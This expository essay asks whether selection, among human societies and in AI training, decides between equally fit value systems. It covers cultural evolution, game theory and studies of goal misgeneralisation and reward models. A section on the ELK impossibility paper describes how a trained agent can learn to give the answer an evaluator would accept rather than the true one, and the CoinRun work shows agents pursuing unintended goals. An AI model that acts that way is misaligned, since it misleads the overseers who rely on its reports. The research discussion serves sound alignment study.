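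Turchin doubts that these wars select between cultures. Clans belong to tribes, tribes to dialect groups, and dialect groups to whole peoples such as the Enga. Most clan wars take place within one people, between clans that speak the same language. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, so whole cultures there must rarely replace one another. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and forests. On the Eurasian steppe, where armies could move easily, a few languages spread over thousands of kilometres and replaced others. How strongly competition narrows the range of values may therefore depend on the terrain.

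In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich point out that most members of a defeated New Guinea clan survived and joined other groups, which would prevent selection of genes but still allow selection of customs. But they concede that the New Guinea cases contain little information about which customs might have helped the winners. Their better example is the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment that a groom's family makes to the bride's, led the Nuer to maintain larger tribes, so they could bring more fighters to a dispute. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many Dinka families. Both sets of customs could support a society of herders, but Nuer customs gave the Nuer an advantage in fighting over land.

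Fewer value systems would remain after a long period of such wars, but that alone would not prove that the survivors were fitter. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* examines traits that don't affect anyone's success. Frequent extinction of local groups still lowers total diversity, because customs disappear along with the groups that happened to have them.

### Rare shocks

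Mistakes inside a group can also move it from one norm to another. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models people who usually do what currently works best but occasionally choose at random. In H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), people respond to a limited sample of others' recent choices and also make mistakes. In both models, enough mistakes will eventually coincide to upset any convention, but a population spends more time at conventions that take more mistakes to upset. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends at it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

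Suppose each of twenty stag hunters makes the wrong choice in one season out of twenty. If six of them go after hares in the same season, everyone else will do better hunting hares the next season. If all twenty were hunting hares, sixteen would have to go after stag in the same season before everyone preferred stag.

| Change of norm | Hunters who must err together | Chance in any one season |
|---|---|---|
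| From stag to hares | 6 of 20 | 1 in 3,000 |
| From hares to stag | 16 of 20 | 1 in 160 quadrillion |

The group will therefore settle on hunting hares, because it is safer, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. A hunter who thinks her partner equally likely to do either can expect a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hares. Game theorists call the safer equilibrium risk-dominant, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob found that rare mistakes select it in games of this kind, whether or not it is better for everyone.

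This again matters less in larger groups. Among a hundred hunters, 26 would have to err together, which would happen about once in 370 billion seasons. Real shocks may still change a large group, because people's mistakes often have a common cause. A snowstorm that keeps a third of the hunters near home would be enough in a group of twenty or two thousand. Change is also quicker when people deal only with their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993). If each hunter pairs only with the neighbours on either side of her, two adjacent hunters who switch to hunting hares can start a change that spreads along the whole row.

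The result also depends on people making mistakes equally often under both norms. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that if the rate of mistakes can differ between states, rare mistakes can select any of the stable equilibria. Suppose that stag hunters are content and stray only 1% of the time, while hare hunters are bored and try stag 30% of the time. The group of twenty then switches from stag to hare about once in 29 million seasons and from hare to stag about once in 180,000, so it spends most of its time hunting stag.

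Someone who deliberately and consistently departs from a norm is more likely to change it than someone who departs from it by mistake. Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). Groups of 20 to 30 people online first settled on a name for a pictured face, and the researchers then added people who always used a different name. Once these people made up about a quarter of the group, the rest usually switched. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game among language models. Committed minorities could overturn a convention there too, but how large they had to be depended on the model and on the existing convention. In both studies, the new convention was as useful as the one it replaced.

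In the stag hunt, shocks push groups toward hunting hares, while competition between groups favors hunting stag. The rates of the two determine the outcome. Suppose there are many groups of twenty, with one hunting season a year. Shocks cause about 0.8% of stag-hunting groups to switch to hares each generation. If groups go extinct at the median New Guinea rate and hunting stag prevents one extinction in five, competition raises the ratio of stag-hunting to hare-hunting groups by about 4% per generation. The two forces balance when roughly four groups in five hunt stag. Without competition between groups, nearly all of them would eventually hunt hares.

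### Changing a rule on purpose

An equilibrium only has to withstand people who depart from it individually. If the grain-burning villagers can hold a meeting, they can all agree to keep their grain and stop punishing anyone who does. Smith thinks people often do this. He accepts that cultural groups compete, but he doubts that groups stay at different equilibria because their members copy the majority or indiscriminately punish norm-breakers. In his view, people evaluate norms and reshape them for their own reasons where they can. When their own success depends on the group's, especially in a conflict, this often leads them to norms that benefit the group.

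Meetings should remove norms that are bad for everyone much faster than clan extinctions would, but they do less to choose between equally fit norms. If landowners get 70 sacks of grain and tenants get 30, both sides can see that an equal split is possible, but the landowners will vote against it. Villagers may also disagree about whether their norm is wasteful, since those who believe that the dead need grain will not think it is.

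When interests conflict, the outcome depends on who has more power. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, criticises models in which individuals choose whom to copy. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately imposed norms for the common good. He thinks people can in principle impose almost any system of norms, but that those that frustrate many people's evolved desires are less stable because people resist them. A rule that parents must abandon their children would need constant enforcement, while a rule about which hand to eat with would need hardly any. Human nature therefore rules out some value systems but does not determine which of the others a society adopts.

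Shared instincts do not directly produce shared norms either. Edvard Westermarck explained the incest taboo by an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with. Cofnas objects that the aversion is to having sex with one's own childhood companions, whereas the taboo forbids anyone to have sex with a sibling. Something else must turn the personal aversion into a public rule, and it could have produced a different rule.

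### What most societies praise

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (*Is It Good to Cooperate?*, 2019) tested the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They derived from it seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should approve of: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting prior possession. They then searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages on ethics, and recorded whether people there regarded each behaviour as good or bad. People judged the behaviour good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where according to one ethnographer people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

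Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. There was too much text to read by hand, so they compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and used software to count them. They again found evidence of most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between societies that get food in different ways.

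These results make it hard to believe that selection could produce just any morality. Nobody in the sample lived by the reverse of all seven principles. But the studies measured whether people approve of a behaviour, or how often descriptions of their morality mention it. They did not measure how people rank one good thing against another. In the example of the hungry man who takes grain from a full store, a village that sides with the owner and one that sides with the hungry man may both praise generosity and respect for property. Their value systems are incompatible, yet both would count as evidence of agreement in the study of 60 societies.

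There is a lot of room for this kind of disagreement. If a society ranked the seven principles and always followed the higher one when two conflicted, it would have 5,040 possible orders to choose from. Real societies weigh principles against each other in more complicated ways, which allows even more variation. The list also omits much of what people moralise about, including food, dress and the treatment of the dead. The researchers chose the seven behaviours because cooperation requires them, so they were looking where agreement was most likely.

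The cause of the agreement is also uncertain. Societies may have reached the same principles separately because groups without them failed, or they may have inherited them from common ancestors or borrowed them from neighbours. Cofnas believes that all human societies have enforced a few general norms since our species began, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence within the group, and that people have to some extent evolved to learn them readily. If he is right, the 60 societies are not independent trials.

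Some agreement is much more recent. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have converged on liberalism because people have come to recognise that it is correct. Cofnas instead argues that they converged because many people gain from liberal rules, and because prosperous states suppress violence and make it easier for people to empathise with one another. If he is right, liberalism spread because circumstances became more alike, and we can infer little from the trend about what would happen to values if circumstances diverged again.

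### Where societies differ

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) compared how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, however low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often rejected even offers of more than half. The researchers linked these rejections to a local custom that accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

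These societies may have had different values because they lived differently, rather than because different values were equally successful. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. A Lamalera whaling boat needs a crew of a dozen or more, who must then divide a whale, while Machiguenga families produce almost everything they need themselves. Two measures, how much people gained from cooperating outside the family and how much they bought and sold in markets, accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between societies. Sidgwick could say that whale hunters and forest farmers have found the right rules for their circumstances. The remaining 32% might reflect different values that succeed equally well, but the researchers did not measure fitness, and it might also reflect small samples, different understandings of the game, or circumstances that nobody measured.

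*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment on people whose lives were more alike, students in 16 subject pools from Boston and Nottingham to Athens and Muscat. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or contribute them to a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens per token contributed. After seeing what the others had given, a member could spend a token to take three from another member. Everywhere, people punished those who gave less than they did. In some cities they also punished those who gave as much or more, and the threat of punishment did little to raise contributions there. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

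Boston's pattern was much more productive than Athens's in this game. Before subtracting the losses from punishment, a typical member earned about 31 tokens per round in Boston and 23 in Athens. If groups from the two cities had competed on earnings alone, Boston's would have won easily. But the students played among strangers for an hour or two, and people who resent a stranger's conspicuous generosity may be reliable friends to those they know. We therefore can't infer from the game how well each city's habits serve the people who live there.

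People punished generous group members more often where tax evasion and fare-dodging were more tolerated, and where the rule of law was weaker. These facts are hard to classify because weak courts could be part of the environment that people's values are adapted to, but those values also help determine how well courts work. The courts and the habit of punishing cooperators may therefore belong to the same equilibrium. The same goes for markets in the 15 small-scale societies. When a society's norms have shaped its circumstances, a difference in circumstances doesn't show that only one set of values could have succeeded there.

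The most useful comparisons are therefore between neighbours whose norms have done little to shape their surroundings. Richerson and colleagues report that populations with the same environment and technology often have quite different institutions. Besides work on the Nuer and the Dinka, they cite Sonya Salamon's *Prairie Patrimony* (1992), an anthropological study of farming communities in Illinois. Families of German descent tended to regard a farm as something to keep in the family, while those of British Protestant descent tended to run it as a business. They had similar land, the same markets and the same laws, and both kinds of community lasted for generations. This comes close to showing that the same conditions can support incompatible values, but a few generations is too short a time to rule out a small difference in fitness.

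### Two kinds of contingency

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill calls a state of affairs contingent to the extent that it depends on a small number of specific actions. *Jane Eyre* is very contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not. The extinction of the glyptodonts, huge relatives of the armadillo, was probably not very contingent, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would have killed them later.

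MacAskill gives two reasons why the outcome of evolution might be contingent. There may be several equilibria, with early events determining which one a population reaches. Or there may be only one, but the population may take so long to reach it that its starting point matters for a very long time. He thinks cultural evolution works in a similar way, and that equilibria with equal cultural fitness can differ greatly in moral value. His example is the vegetarianism of many Hindus and Buddhists, which is a very good outcome if eating meat is wrong.

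Suppose that in one valley 99% of people follow an old rule and 1% follow a new one, while in the next valley the shares are reversed. If each rule is stable once common, the valleys will remain different until something disrupts them. If instead the new rule has an advantage of 1% per generation everywhere, both valleys will eventually follow it. But in the first valley, the new rule will take 2,500 years to grow from 1% to 2.7% of people, and about 23,000 years to reach 99%. In either case, a traveller who visited in the first few thousand years would see two valleys with opposite and apparently settled customs. She would see much the same if the two rules were equally fit and the populations large enough for drift to be slow, or if each rule suited the soil of the valley where it was common.

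She could learn more by watching how the minority in each valley fares. People who follow the rare rule do worse in both valleys when several equilibria exist, but people who follow the new rule do better in both when there is only one. But an advantage of 1% per generation would be very hard to detect in one lifetime, and a population might never reach an equilibrium because the equilibria keep changing.

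The speed at which customs change provides some indirect evidence. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites comparative studies in which customs tied to the physical environment changed more slowly than those tied to social structure. One suggested reason is that social customs make little difference to survival and may have several equally effective equilibria. However, neutral customs drift more easily than conventions that have settled at one of several equilibria, so rapid change supports neutrality more than it supports multiple equilibria.

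History has few repeated trials, so historians have to estimate what would have happened without particular people and events. MacAskill contrasts two historians' views on the abolition of slavery. David Eltis thinks the rise of liberal and free-market ideas in northwestern Europe made abolition very likely, while Christopher Leslie Brown thinks the British campaign against slavery was an accident that might easily never have happened. Even if Brown is right, another movement might have ended slavery a century or a millennium later, in which case the contingency was of the slow kind.

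MacAskill expects economic and technological progress to be much less contingent than moral change. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, he asked listeners to imagine thousands of societies of which only one is growing. In the long run, that one becomes the whole economy. If a thousand societies start at the same size and only one grows, by 1% a year, it is larger than all the others combined after about 700 years. This is competition between groups again, and it favours any values that growth requires. It does not favour either side of a disagreement between two growing societies about eating animals, unless the disagreement affects how fast they grow. MacAskill suggested that if the Industrial Revolution had happened in India, there might be no large-scale factory farming today.

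He also thinks that good moral arguments influence what people come to believe, but only weakly. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect future people to converge on the correct moral view and act on it by default, even with much greater resources and more time to reflect. People who start with different moral intuitions may reason carefully and still reach different conclusions, and some may know what is right but have no interest in doing it.

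## Values learned by trained artificial systems

Researchers can train an artificial system a hundred times, changing one condition or only the random factors in training, and compare the values the resulting systems learn. They can't do this with human history, for example by rerunning it with the Industrial Revolution in India to see what people would have come to value. If training is enough like selection, these experiments can test whether selection under the same conditions produces different values.

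### How training resembles selection

A neural network is a program with adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step calculates which small change in the weights would raise a score fastest, and makes that change. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward that the system, called an agent, collects by acting.

Unlike natural selection, which has no designer, training uses a score that a developer chooses and can change if she dislikes the result. Each training step is also designed to raise that score, while mutations occur whether or not they help. Because training changes a single network gradually, it tends to find a good solution near the starting point even if equally good ones exist elsewhere. The network's architecture, meaning how its parts connect, makes some solutions easier to reach than others.

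The effect of the starting point is easiest to see in language models, which produce text by giving a probability to each possible next word. Developers first train such a model to predict a huge body of text (pretraining). They then reward good answers while penalising large departures from the pretrained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result, which real algorithms approximate. If an answer y has starting probability p(y) and earns reward r(y), its probability after training is proportional to

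p(y) × e^(β·r(y)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. The same formula describes a population in which variant y starts with share p(y) and leaves e^r(y) copies per generation, for β generations. Suppose a model answers "freedom" three times as often as "love", and both answers earn the same reward. After ideal training it will still answer "freedom" three times as often, however large β is.

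*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the starting point by making a target answer more or less likely before the rewards begin. One reason to expect an effect is that training can only reward answers the model produces. If a model gives the right answer once in 100 attempts, a batch of 128 attempts has a 72% chance of including it, compared with 1.3% if the model gives it once in 10,000. Simple Standing had a similar problem among people who never helped. It almost never became common, although it could have lasted if it had.

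### Ambiguous training environments

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are best for both in every situation that training includes. Ada and Bruno's camp was ambiguous in this sense until the trader arrived.

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a row of five cells and moves one cell at a time. A coin is worth 10 points if the agent reaches it on the first move, and 10% less for each further move. During training the coin is always in cell 5, at the right end. One agent has learned to reach the coin and another has learned to go right.

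| Position of the coin | Score of the agent that seeks the coin | Score of the agent that goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 (training) | 9 | 9 |
| Cell 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Cell 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 9 | 0 |

Both agents still go right when the coin is moved to cell 4, so that test doesn't distinguish them. When the coin is in cell 1, the first agent prefers finishing there to finishing in cell 5, and the second has the opposite preference. Their goals are incompatible, although their training scores were identical. If the designer had put the coin in cell 1 in 2% of the training games, the second agent would have averaged 0.18 points less than the first, and training could have favored the first.

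Friedl and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a training method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal outside training. The first assumption is that the method might produce any agent that does as well as possible in the training situations. The second is that the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that leads to much worse results elsewhere. The result follows because an agent that switches to the wrong goal outside training can still do as well as possible during training, so the method might produce it.

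The result depends mostly on its first condition, which real training methods don't meet. They favour solutions that are simple or close to the starting point, so they are not indifferent between all the agents with the highest score. The result therefore shows that the score alone can't guarantee the intended goal, but not how often training will fail to produce that goal.

The paper is mainly about honesty. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers without making a mistake. Giving the correct answer and giving the answer the engineer would accept then score equally well, but they lead to different answers about code whose faults are too subtle for her to notice. If she makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn their pattern, predicting her opinion scores higher than reporting the truth.

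### Which rewards lead to the same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns points to each step based on the agent's state s, its action a and the next state s′. The paper is mainly about inferring reward functions from what people do or prefer, but this result applies to any agent that maximises reward.

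Doubling every reward, like doubling every utility, makes no real difference. Other changes that look just as harmless can alter the best behaviour. Suppose the designer of the grid adds 3 points for every step to the right. An agent in cell 4 can take the coin at once for 13 points. If it steps left, then right, and then takes the coin, it gets 2.7 + 10.53 = 13.23. If it paces between cells 3 and 4 forever, it gets about 14.2, so the best behaviour is never to take the coin.

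Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus never causes this problem. Each move from cell s to cell s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount per move (0.9 in the grid) and Φ assigns any number to each cell, with zero where the game ends. The bonuses along every route from a given cell then have the same discounted total, so they don't change how the routes rank. Two agents whose rewards differ only in this way have the same value system.

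Other reward functions share their best behaviour but express different values. According to the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a reward function R₂ has the same best behaviour as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that are best under R₁. Here E is the average over possible next states, and Ψ(s) is how much it is worth to be in state s under the new rewards. The best actions must achieve this value and all the others must fall short of it, but the theorem leaves open how far short they fall, and in what order.

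Suppose cell 3 of the grid also has a red door and a blue door, and leaving by either ends the game. One agent gets 2 points for the red door and 1 for the blue, and the other gets the reverse. Since the coin is worth 9 points from there, both agents always go for the coin. If somebody blocks the corridor to the coin, the agents leave by different doors. Training on behaviour can therefore determine an agent's first choice everywhere without determining how it ranks the alternatives.

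Agents that agree in one environment can also disagree when the consequences of an act change. Suppose a machine dispenses a red or a blue token with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 points for either colour, and another gives 10 for red and 0 for blue, so using the machine is worth 5 points on average under both. If nine in ten tokens are red instead, the average stays at 5 under the first function but rises to 9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can agree on the average reward of every act in one environment, yet disagree by any amount in another environment about each act whose consequences differ there. This kind of ambiguity arises only if rewards can depend on what happens after an act, as well as on the state and the act itself.

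Asking people to compare courses of action can reveal more than watching what they do. If people mistakenly choose the option they value less more often when two options are close in value, and these errors follow a particular formula, their error rates show how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Unlimited comparisons of this kind between short stretches of behaviour would determine all the rewards except those for impossible steps. Data from several environments would also reduce the ambiguity. But real data are limited, and people's mistakes may not follow the formula.

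### A hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that chance alone can produce such differences. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small component that gives the final answer.

On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. A second test used sentences for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will answer that it does. On sentences like these, scores ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

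McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions were equally good and that small accidents determined which one training found. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supported this, reporting that the copies that used grammar and the copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, so a path between them passes through weights that score worse. In this respect they are more like countries that drive on different sides of the road than like neutral variants that drift can mix.

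These copies had different skills, not different values. One set of answers was correct, and nothing suggests that the copies ranked outcomes differently.

### Agents that learned a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) brought goals into this line of research. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level while still avoiding the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it for a different goal. However, agents trained this way reached the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

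Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that missed all of those coins would have lost only 0.2 points per level on average, so even a small difference in score could affect what agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was also enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned points only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. An agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful, even after it had enough to open every chest. Keys had become a goal for the agent, although they had been useful only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care more about food and love than about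 how many descendants they have.

Langosco and colleagues report that their CoinRun agents behaved consistently across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. Both goals earned the same score, but the learning method favoured the same one each time. This undermines the assumption that an agent learns the goal its designer rewards. It does not show that the same training can produce different goals, so it is weaker evidence of contingency than it first appears.

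Evidence for the stronger claim comes from a simpler setting. Langosco and colleagues had also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour, 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version. They concluded that the agents detected their goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed used in training could change which object an agent preferred.

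An agent's earlier training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned one goal each, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then had every agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that had never been goals.

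Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often an agent would choose one object over the other. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had something close to a ranking of outcomes, even outside the tested range.

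These rankings depended on the agents' training history. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents could therefore learn the same two tasks and end up with different values. A model with only a few parameters could predict an agent's preferences well from its training history, so the differences were not random.

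### The same preference data, different starting models

Some of the best evidence about values in language models comes from Christian and colleagues' study of reward models, which score possible answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. Developers make a reward model by adjusting an existing language model using pairs of answers in which the better answer is labeled.

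The researchers first examined ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama models and others from Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word in its vocabulary. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, such as "success", and about communion, such as "friends". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The two groups of models had performed similarly on a standard test of reward models.

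Different developers had made these models in different ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and stopped changing about a third of the way through. Larger datasets left a smaller gap, and with about 100,000 pairs of answers most of it disappeared. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserved more of the starting model.

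Each of MacAskill's two kinds of contingency fits some of these results. The gap is smaller with larger datasets, which suggests that training slowly reaches a single final set of values. But the early halt within each run and the Qwen results give some support to there being several such sets.

The starting models already differed in the probabilities they gave "freedom" and "love", so the reward models probably inherited the difference from pretraining. Sidgwick could therefore reply that the conditions were never the same. But the reward models were trained on data from people with one set of preferences, and they still ranked some answers differently.

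### How training narrows expressed values

In the formula for ideal training, two answers keep their original ratio only if they receive exactly the same reward. Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a model starts by giving each equally often. Under the usual model of preference data, A receives about 0.2 more reward than B. The trained model gives answer A 55% of the time with β = 1, but stronger training amplifies this slight majority to 88% with β = 10 and more than 99.99% with β = 50.

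*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) studied this narrowing in three language models, using questions about everyday decisions. Each question offered two reasonable actions that expressed opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of six dimensions, making twelve runs per model.

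In the main set of runs, the copies soon chose the kind of answer they had been rewarded for on nearly all new questions. This happened for both ends of every dimension, even where the original model had leaned the other way. It also happened on topics that training had left out, such as work and family, and when the models answered in their own words. Dierking and colleagues infer that training had changed the underlying value and not just particular answers.

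The copies also became worse at adopting the opposite view when a user asked for it. They usually failed because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed that view, and seldom because they refused to give an answer they recognised. Training them further to recognise the view restored much of the lost ability and left their usual answers mostly unchanged. The researchers rewarded one side on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how one-sided commercial training is.

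These results make uniform answers hard to interpret. A model may always give the individualist answer even though its training rewarded that answer only slightly more than the collectivist one. Models from different companies may also agree because their developers reward similar answers, rather than because other values would have scored badly under any reasonable test.

### How far this extends to whole value systems

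The experiments show that systems with nearly equal scores can have very different skills outside the tested range, and that chance alone can change a simple goal. The evidence about broader values is more limited. Christian and colleagues found systematic differences in how models ranked one-word answers, but these were differences between different starting models. Dierking and colleagues changed values across many topics, but by rewarding opposite answers. Neither experiment shows that the same model, trained in the same way, can acquire two broad and incompatible value systems by chance.

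A direct test would be to train many copies of one large model with different seeds, check that they score about equally well, and compare their choices in unfamiliar situations. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare because training large models is expensive. Its experiments, on cognitive biases in language models, used three seeds. If one run in ten produced unusual values, there would be a 73% chance that three runs included no such case, while a hundred runs would almost certainly include at least one.

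There is also some reason to expect less variation among large models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, larger models became more alike again, but smaller ones did not. This convergence was more reliable for common words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, which people need to state values. An average over many words could also hide opposite answers to a few moral questions, much as the standard test hid the differences between McCoy's copies.

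A trained system may not have a single value system. The CoinRun agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The reward component estimated the highest future reward for standing just in front of the wall, but the agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

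## Whether a fit value system is likely to be good

Training the CoinRun agents kept whatever scored well, and selection among people likewise keeps whatever succeeds. Neither process responds to how good the values are, except where goodness affects success. If several value systems can succeed equally well, how likely is the surviving one to be good?

### The argument from ties

The argument has three premises:

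1. Several incompatible value systems are tied in fitness.
2. An impartial standard ranks some of them above others.
3. Selection doesn't reliably sort value systems that are tied, so chance or the starting point settles which of them survives.

If all of this is true, a value system's survival does not show that it is the best of those that could have survived.

Equally fit value systems support the argument only if they lead to different outcomes for somebody, now or when conditions change. Driving on the left and driving on the right, for example, are equally safe, so an impartial judge has no reason to prefer either. Ada and Bruno also do equally well by a standard that considers only outcomes, as long as no trader comes to the camp with a pill.

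Someone could avoid the argument by claiming that survival is the only standard of goodness. On that view, equally fit value systems are equally good by definition. Sidgwick rejected this view in papers of 1876 and 1877. As Lillehammer recounts, Sidgwick attributed to Frederick Pollock, a follower of Darwin, the idea that the ultimate good is "being with the promise of future being", and thought it conflicted hopelessly with common sense. For example, suppose two populations are equally likely to last a million years, but everyone in one is contented and everyone in the other is in constant pain. If survival is the ultimate good, neither population is better off in any way that matters.

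Darwin's standard lay between these views. He equated the general good with "the greatest number of individuals in full vigour and health", whereas Sidgwick wanted the greatest happiness. Health is closer to fitness than happiness is, so selection would favor what is good by Darwin's standard more often than what is good by Sidgwick's, though not always, since a population can also grow by having many sickly children. Sidgwick objected that a standard based on perfecting a creature's faculties, whatever they are, can't distinguish higher forms of existence from lower ones.

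Sidgwick also argued in *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice* (1876) that if evolution produced all the moral principles people have ever held, it produced contradictory ones too, so knowing where they came from doesn't show which are true. Knowing that two rival principles have both survived doesn't show which is true either.

### Why fitness could still be evidence of goodness

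Fitness and goodness can be related even when chance decides among equally fit value systems. Suppose an impartial judge gives each of 100 value systems a different score from 1 to 100. Selection removes 90 of them, and chance picks one of the remaining ten, which are equally fit.

| What selection removes | Average score of the one that survives | Chance that it is the best of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
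| The 90 worst | 95.5 | 1 in 10 |
| 90 at random | 50.5 | 1 in 100 |
| The 90 best | 5.5 | none |

Every row has a ten-way tie. If selection removes the worst systems, survival is excellent evidence that a value system is good but poor evidence that it is the best. But if selection removes the best systems, survival is evidence against a system being good. We can't tell from the ties which row we are in, so we need evidence about what selection rewards.

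How much is lost by missing the best value system depends on how much the surviving ones differ in value. In the example, if selection removes the 90 worst, the worst survivor still scores 91. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the real differences are far larger. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from their earlier conclusion that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be, and has since raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, a value system could be much better than most and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

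### Equal harvests, unequal welfare

The two conventions for dividing a harvest show how value systems can be equally fit but not equally good. Suppose a village's success depends only on its total harvest, because each sack that anyone sells pays for the same length of defensive wall. A village where landowners and tenants take 50 sacks each is then exactly as fit as one where landowners take 70 and tenants take 30. But suppose a household's welfare is the square root of its grain, since the tenth sack relieves more hardship than the sixtieth. The total welfare of a landowner and a tenant is then

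- √50 + √50 = 14.14 with the equal split, and
- √70 + √30 = 13.84 with the 70/30 split.

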